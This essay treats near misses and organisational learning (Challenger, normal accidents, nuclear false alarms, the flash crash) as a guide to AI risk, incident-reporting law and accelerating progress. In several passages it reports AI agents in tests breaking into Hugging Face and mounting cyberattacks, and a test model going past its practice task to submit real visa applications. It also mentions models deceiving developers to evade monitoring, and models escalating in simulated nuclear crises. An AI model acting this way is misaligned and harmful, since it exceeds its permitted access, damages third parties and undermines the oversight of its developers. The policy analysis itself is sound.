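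NASA redesigned the joint, which never caused another accident. Insulating foam had also broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many flights, and NASA had come to treat this mostly as a maintenance matter. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return because foam had damaged its wing during launch, and another seven astronauts died. NASA had learned about O-rings, but it had either kept or resumed its habit of accepting unexplained damage.

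### Normal accidents

Better habits may not be enough in some technologies. Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly and directly that operators have little chance to intervene. Nuclear power plants were his main example. An added safety device makes a system more complex and may create new ways to fail, as the collision-avoidance system did over Überlingen. On this view, learning from one accident helps only a little because the next will involve a different combination of faults.

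A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where accidents were rarer than the danger of the work would suggest. Leaders there made safety a priority, crews trained constantly, and people could act on a problem without waiting for permission, so even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

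The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records. Less successful organisations might have used the same practices, so the group's work cannot show that those practices would produce a good record elsewhere. Even decades without an accident would not refute Perrow's theory, because it gives no date by which the inevitable accident should have happened.

Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear forces. These forces had money, discipline and a very strong reason to avoid accidents, so if the Berkeley group was right, they should have had few serious near misses and learned from those they had. Sagan found many serious near misses, often with causes nobody had anticipated.

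During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The system also sounded alarms at other bases, but someone had wired it incorrectly at Volk Field in Wisconsin, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

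In another case, a safety measure could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 the B-52 caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had crashed onto the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the base and the bomber at once, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

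Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that commanders had reasons to describe a near miss as proof that the safety system worked, which made learning harder. Defenders of the Berkeley view can answer that none of these events led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a war over decades of handling tens of thousands of weapons. Sagan's cases show that faults were common and took unexpected forms, but they cannot show that catastrophe was inevitable.

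### Damascus, Arkansas

On the evening of September 18, 1980, a technician working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell about 80 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's fuel tank. The crew could not stop the leak and left the control centre, so they could no longer read its gauges. About eight and a half hours after the socket fell, the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The explosion threw the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. It had a yield of 9 megatons, more than twice that of either Goldsboro bomb.

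Much of the accident matches Perrow's description. It began with a trivial event, the fuel tank sat where a falling tool could hit it, and people in several places disagreed about what was happening underground. But better practice could also have prevented it. The technician had brought a ratchet, although the current instructions called for a torque wrench, and the Air Force knew the missile's propellants were dangerous. Two airmen had died after a leak at another Titan II site, in Kansas, in 1978. The accident supports both theories to some extent, so it is a poor test between them.

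The warhead's safety devices worked. The government announced in October 1981 that it would retire the Titan II, which was old and hazardous, but the last missiles stayed in service until 1987.

### How long the lessons took

| Event | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline in service, August 1963 | 10 months |
| Inspection of American weapons in Europe, late 1960 | Presidential order for locks, June 1962 | About 18 months |
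| Airliner crash near Washington, December 1974 | Confidential reporting run by NASA, April 1976 | 16 months |
| Challenger, January 1986 | First flight with redesigned joints, September 1988 | 2 years 8 months |
| Damascus, September 1980 | Last Titan II out of service, 1987 | Nearly 7 years |

The hotline is the clearest case of fast learning after a near miss. People had proposed a direct line before the crisis, and it was cheap and did not require either side to give up any weapons. The two governments first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war.

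Locks took longer because they involved a trade-off between preventing unauthorised use and ensuring that weapons would work in a war. In late 1960, members of Congress toured bases in Europe where American nuclear weapons were ready for use by allied forces, and found that little more than a lone guard kept some of them under American control. Engineers developed a lock that would keep a weapon from working without a code, and Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, without needing a near miss to prompt the change. Many officers worried that codes would fail to arrive in a war, and American missile submarines operated without a code from outside until the 1990s.

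In aviation, one near miss did not lead to industry-wide change. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

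The FAA started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the following year. The programme has received more than two million reports, which NASA makes available to everyone in aviation after removing names. The collision at Reagan National shows that collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them.

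The speed of these changes is a poor guide to how serious each event was. Three of the five followed a disaster, and only the hotline resulted from a near miss alone. But these are well-known successes, and a fair count would also include forgotten small repairs, such as Strategic Air Command's new rule after the false alarms of June 1980, and near misses that led to no change.

### What AI developers must report

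AI has no equivalent of NASA's reporting system. California has the most developed American law, Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, and FindLaw, a legal reference site, list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that the law covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if this leads to death or injury
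- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it

Only the last of these covers near misses that cause no harm, and it covers only a narrow type. A catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

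Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, and state officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, including by extending it to models still in training or testing (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That extension matters because most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

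New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have covered some events that caused no harm, such as a model acting on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final law follows California's more closely, so it probably leaves out most near misses.

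In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines by their results. These include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice also asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI, but the rules did not require an independent investigation. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) cites another case involving OpenAI that fell below the EU threshold.

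The public therefore knows about the incidents of 2026 mainly from voluntary statements, the companies that agents attacked, outside researchers and government testers. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had been told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. A pilot could report a harmless error like this to NASA, but there was no established system for Anthropic to use when it reported the incident to the government.

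The White House then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a senior defence official to design a process. Federal agencies have also published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training. None of this yet creates a legal duty like California's.

California may soon require developers to report more kinds of incident, as a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November. The panel would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These are proposals, and legislators do not return until December 7. A shorter deadline would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI was slow to detect the attack rather than to disclose it.

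How much organisations learn also depends on who can read the reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank. But TWA's pilots could not have learned about the mountain from a yearly total, nor would it show a developer which sandbox fault another had just discovered.

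Aviation's protection for people who report mistakes is harder to copy. In the same week as the panel's recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and other companies may now be more careful about what they report voluntarily. Protection for reporting can coexist with liability, since NASA's system does not protect pilots who report accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that reports a harmless escape and still leave it liable for damage to someone else's systems.

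Rules for the largest developers would still miss some dangers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in June in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such models run on the user's own machine, so the company that made the model might never find out if someone lost control of such a worm.

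## Whether faster change makes a catastrophic mistake more likely

Organisations take months or years to act on a near miss, so the lessons help less if the next one comes sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the possible effects of a faster pace with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of the century after 1925 happen in a single decade.

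If the century after 1925 were compressed into ten years, astronauts would land on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would come in late 1928 and last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that there would be more than one nuclear near miss a year at this pace. Based on the longer list of near misses by Baum and colleagues, there would be about eight a year.

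The paper supports this point with Robert Kennedy's remark about deciding within twenty-four hours. It argues that faster progress would cause special problems because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but it does not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

### People who do not speed up

If everything ran ten times faster, including thought and conversation, only the dates would change. Kennedy would fit 200 minutes' worth of thinking into 20 minutes. The danger comes from an uneven speed-up, in which technology moves faster while people and institutions keep their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

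The first version exaggerates one part of the problem. Faster weapons or communications make a crisis shorter, but faster invention in general does not automatically do so. If invention had been faster but the American air force had still needed several days to prepare a strike on Cuba, Kennedy would have had those days to reconsider. Ballistic missiles cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes while technology as a whole was advancing at its ordinary pace.

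Faster change directly shortens the time between crises. The hotline between Washington and Moscow took ten months to set up after the Cuban missile crisis. At the historical rate on Baum and colleagues' list, fewer than one near miss would happen in ten months. At ten times that rate, about seven would happen before this first repair was in place.

### A model of total risk

Suppose a period contains N crises, and each has the same conversion probability, p. If the crises are independent, the chance that at least one becomes a catastrophe is:

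total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 60 crises has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, the total risk is 26 percent. If the chance is 2 percent, the total risk is 70 percent. These values are only illustrations, though both lie within the wide range consistent with the nuclear record.

The formula contains no term for speed. Sixty crises in seven years carry the same total risk as sixty crises in seventy years, although the risk per year is ten times higher. Faster change raises the total risk only if it increases the number of crises or the conversion probability. If it raised the conversion probability from 0.5 to 2 percent, the number of crises would have to fall from 60 to about 15 to keep the total risk at 26 percent.

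Faster change could raise the average chance that a crisis becomes a catastrophe, even if nobody made worse decisions under pressure. Suppose that chance starts at 2 percent and falls to 0.5 percent once people fix a certain flaw. If they fix it after five crises, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 60 crises is 31 percent. If crises come ten times as fast and the fix takes just as long, people finish it after 50 crises, and the chance rises to 65 percent. This effect depends on organisations learning from near misses, since one that treats every escape as proof of safety would gain nothing from more time.

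### Decisions under time pressure

People may also make worse decisions when they have less time. In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), the political scientist Ole Holsti compared the Cuban missile crisis with the outbreak of the First World War. He found in the diplomatic papers of 1914 that leaders became more concerned about time as war approached. They also tended to believe that their own side had few choices left while their enemies were still free to back down, so each government could leave it to the other to stop.

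But the two crises were about equally long. Twelve days passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war, compared with thirteen in the Cuban crisis. Governments used the time differently. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia only 48 hours to reply, and the armies had mobilisation plans that were hard to stop. Kennedy chose a blockade partly because it gave Khrushchev time to think. The comparison suggests that leaders can create or relieve time pressure themselves, but two cases cannot show much more.

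Laboratory experiments also suggest that haste does not always make people reckless. In 1981 Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz found that people who had to choose quickly between gambles took fewer risks and paid more attention to what they might lose. But someone choosing a gamble can see which option is safer, while in a nuclear crisis a leader who fears a surprise attack may think that striking first is the cautious choice.

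The false alarms described earlier suggest, more precisely, that losing time does little harm until people can no longer finish their checks, and then it does a great deal. In November 1979, American officers had time to check the reported attack against the sensors. The same check might have taken too long if the report had been of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast. A small loss of time can therefore do more harm than a large one if it leaves too little time to check.

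### Half a second in Chicago

In financial markets, events can move too fast for any human check. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500, an index of American shares. According to the regulators' report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders bought and sold more, the program sold faster.

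Over the next 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the level that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the Chicago exchange, said the price then fell 12.75 points, or about 1 percent, in roughly half a second. The exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still submit or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

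The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation.

No supervisor could have understood the half-second fall in time to stop it, and the five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out its cause. The pause probably helped because it gave buyers, many of them using programs, a chance to return. Engineers had chosen its trigger and length well before that afternoon, when they had time to think about the decision.

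Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so a sudden change in their programs' behavior does not seem to explain the crash. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund meant to sell. The order was far larger than these buyers could absorb. That could happen in a slow market too, although people would have longer to notice.

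A committee that advised the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news caused the next crash, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The exchange could also halt buyers and sellers at once, and exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, whereas in a military crisis nobody can pause both armed forces at once or undo an explosion.

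### Races against nobody

Some of the worst mistakes in periods of fast change were about how far ahead a rival was. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb, because chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission. Their warnings helped start the American project. In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full bomb programme, which would have taken years and used materials and workers that the war effort needed. American investigators did not find convincing evidence of this until November 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the American project, then left, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

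In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite, and an official American panel warned of a "missile gap." American intelligence then predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Khrushchev contributed to this overestimate by boasting that his factories produced missiles like sausages. The United States had already sped up its own missile programme when a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, against about 40 American missiles. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was far ahead. This exposed Khrushchev's weakness, which may have been one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

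The Soviet Union made a similar error about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating and built the largest programme of its kind in history. The anthrax that leaked at Sverdlovsk came from the Soviet programme.

These examples show that a government can build weapons because it wrongly believes it is in a race, but they do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting its first atomic bomb to take years longer than it did. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable given the evidence available in 1939, even though it turned out to be wrong.

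Faster technological change would make mistakes like these more harmful if intelligence work did not speed up too. It took the Americans 29 months to learn of the German decision. If technology advanced ten times as fast, information delayed by 29 months would be as outdated as 24-year-old information is now. AI could help analysts keep up. Companies also advertise their AI models, whereas governments hid their bomb projects. But companies do not necessarily reveal models they have yet to release.

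A race can be dangerous even when competitors see each other accurately. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which a race is particularly dangerous when the competitors are close together. In the same model, spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems earlier.

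### Less time exposed to danger

The most important counterargument is that slow progress is dangerous too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as the threat of an asteroid strike, lasts as long as people remain in some vulnerable condition, so it grows with time. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from a particular event, such as the first use of a new technology, and does not grow with waiting.

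In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage of technology and because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and later fall as countries grow richer, as some kinds of pollution have done. Faster growth would make the safer period come sooner. In the paper's 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

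Their argument has an important exception, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the paper. If acceleration only brings dangerous experiments forward, their total risk stays the same. But if the risk per year rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases the total risk.

In a hypothetical example, a dangerous stage of technology would last 100 years at the normal pace. Continuing dangers carry a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, whatever the pace. Experiments add 0.02 percent a year at the normal pace, and this added risk rises with the square of the pace, so moving ten times as fast makes the yearly risk from experiments 100 times as high.

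| Pace | Years in the dangerous stage | Risk from continuing dangers | Risk from experiments | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 33% | 1% | 34% |
| Normal | 100 | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Three times | 33 | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Ten times | 10 | 2% | 18% | 20% |

In this example, going three times as fast is safer than keeping the normal pace, but going ten times as fast is no safer than not accelerating. If the yearly risk from experiments rose only in proportion to the pace, it would add up to 2 percent at any speed, and the total risk at ten times the pace would be about 4 percent.

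The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect the dangerous kind of exception: if there were ten times as many experiments but the same number of inspectors, each experiment would get less inspection. Anthropic had a small version of this problem when it produced training tasks faster than it could check them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can add to risk directly, and that extreme policy failures can also reverse their result. Inspectors are often overworked, so 2PM, a business newsletter, overstates the case when it concludes that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions."

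The argument also depends on the next stage of technology ending the existing danger. That was true of the ozone layer, where better chemistry revealed the harm and gave industry substitutes, but it is less clear for nuclear weapons. An AI system that designed better drugs or faster computers would not by itself remove any warheads, so people might pass through the new stage quickly and still face the nuclear risk every year.

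*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a less hopeful case, in which advanced AI runs much of the economy but does nothing to reduce existential risks. In that case, faster growth increases the risk of extinction. The model also shows that even enormous growth is worth only a very small risk of extinction if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people consume more. Both papers start from assumptions about how growth affects risk, and neither can show which assumptions are right.

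### Asking a machine

AI might also speed up decisions. A good AI adviser could summarise the evidence, look for errors and suggest options within seconds, giving a leader back some of the time that technology had taken away. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises, and the results so far give little reason for confidence.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

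The most direct evidence on time pressure comes from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's highest action in each game had a median score of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Claude Sonnet 4's median was about 850 in both cases.

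This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it seems, because the deadline limited the number of turns and did not make GPT-5.2 think faster within a turn. GPT-5.2 probably escalated because losing at the deadline would be final. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, a random accident built into the game had made its chosen action more severe.

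In the games, the models also misjudged their rivals in ways Holsti might have recognised. In one game, Claude had almost won with one turn left, and it took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Models often identified the warning signs in their opponents' behaviour but still predicted restraint.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested more models on a simpler task. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. On those 76, each model chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 percent of its answers. Nearly all of these were threats, since even the model that chose an attack most often did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

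The researchers asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models choose nuclear options more often. A leader with 20 minutes might ask only once and miss the instability that a leader with plenty of time could discover by asking repeatedly.

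Jensen and colleagues point out that these questions had no correct answers, so a nuclear threat was not necessarily a mistake. Developers have since released stronger models, and these tests cover only one use of AI. When a program checks a missile warning against other sensors, its answer is either right or wrong, and engineers can measure its errors. The case for using AI to do this is much stronger than the case for using it to guess what a rival leader will do.

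Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That is a safeguard only if the humans can disagree with the advice they receive, and time pressure makes disagreement harder. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's officers rejected the warnings on their screens because they had a second source of information. A leader whose information all came through one AI system would have no second source to check it against.

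### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will change the world quickly enough to cause this problem. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people using those products. New methods can appear very quickly, but companies and governments need years to reorganise their work. Factory owners did not get large gains from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around it.

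"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are most serious. It cites a review of about 50 uses of AI to make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone would commit a crime, which found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool that hospitals adopted to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is sensible. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant that the doctor already suspected an infection.

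Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that AI can be in the headlines often and still be used lightly. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Regulators can limit a new use that proves dangerous, as they did when they introduced new curbs on trading after the flash crash.

This is a strong reason to doubt that the whole economy will change suddenly. It is a weaker reason to doubt that catastrophic mistakes will happen, because a catastrophe may need only one early user. The first atomic bombs fell less than seven years after the discovery of fission, long before nuclear technology was in everyday use. Armed forces also sometimes adopt equipment before it is reliable. NORAD's computers and the Soviet Oko satellites both went into service with serious faults.

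Narayanan and Kapoor think that risks come mainly from the use of AI rather than from its development. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against this. The agents responsible were taking part in a test, and one of the models involved had never been on sale, so a hospital's slow purchasing process would not have stopped them.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to speed up research because the supply of AI labour was growing fast. They estimated in 2025 that the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while efficiency was improving about tenfold a year. Together, these could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort was growing by less than 5 percent a year. If AI systems ever did as much useful research as humans, total research effort would grow very quickly.

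*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies the loop in which better AI helps people build still better AI. It measures each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another, and then multiplies the elasticities together.

For example, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in AI makes AI research 0.5 percent more productive, and that each 1 percent gain in research productivity improves AI by 0.8 percent. The product of these two effects is 0.4, so an initial gain of 1 percent leads to another gain of 0.4 percent, then 0.16 percent, and so on, for a total of about 1.7 percent. AI has sped up progress, but the effect shrinks with each round. If the product were above one, each round would add more than the last.

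In a rough calculation in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though the loops appear to be getting stronger. The researchers list measurements that AI companies could make and publish to improve the estimate. They also say AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. In that case, AI models might improve very fast while medicine or engineering did not.

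*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a related theory of an intelligence explosion, in which progress feeds on itself when the feedback is stronger than the rising difficulty of research. Progress can also be fast simply because researchers are productive, so speed alone does not show that progress has passed this threshold. If companies share or copy improvements, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold when no single company has, so a regulator who examined each company separately could miss it.

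The present evidence therefore supports an acceleration smaller than tenfold. Time compression can still start well before any explosion. Even at the current pace, OpenAI took nine days to discover the July break-in.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Most of the near misses with good records involve nuclear weapons, so any lesson about AI depends on how similar the two technologies are. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI policy and collected the main objections to the comparison. AI has many uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons have one purpose. Software is hard to detect, and private companies do much of the work on AI. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and nobody knows how quickly it will develop.

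These differences change the model of total risk. Counting crises makes sense for nuclear weapons because a handful of governments own them and an explosion is unmistakable. AI systems act thousands of times a day on behalf of many companies, and some of the harm could build up gradually, as it did with CFCs. The number of crises would then depend heavily on what counts as one. Errors might also be strongly correlated, since copies of the same model are likely to share faults.

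Some of the differences between AI and the historical cases are encouraging. Most failures of AI systems so far have been small enough to survive and study, so developers can learn from accidents as well as near misses. They can run the same test hundreds of times, which is impossible with a historical event like the Cuban missile crisis. A company can also withdraw a model if it still controls every copy.

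Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because it is worth knowing why the policy would fail. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union refused, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Other countries might likewise reject an AI agreement that left one country permanently ahead.

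The nuclear powers later agreed to limit the spread of the weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to one work that Hatz reviews, this became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw that limits were in their interest. The treaty came 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, which is about 70 of the four-month doubling times measured for AI agents.
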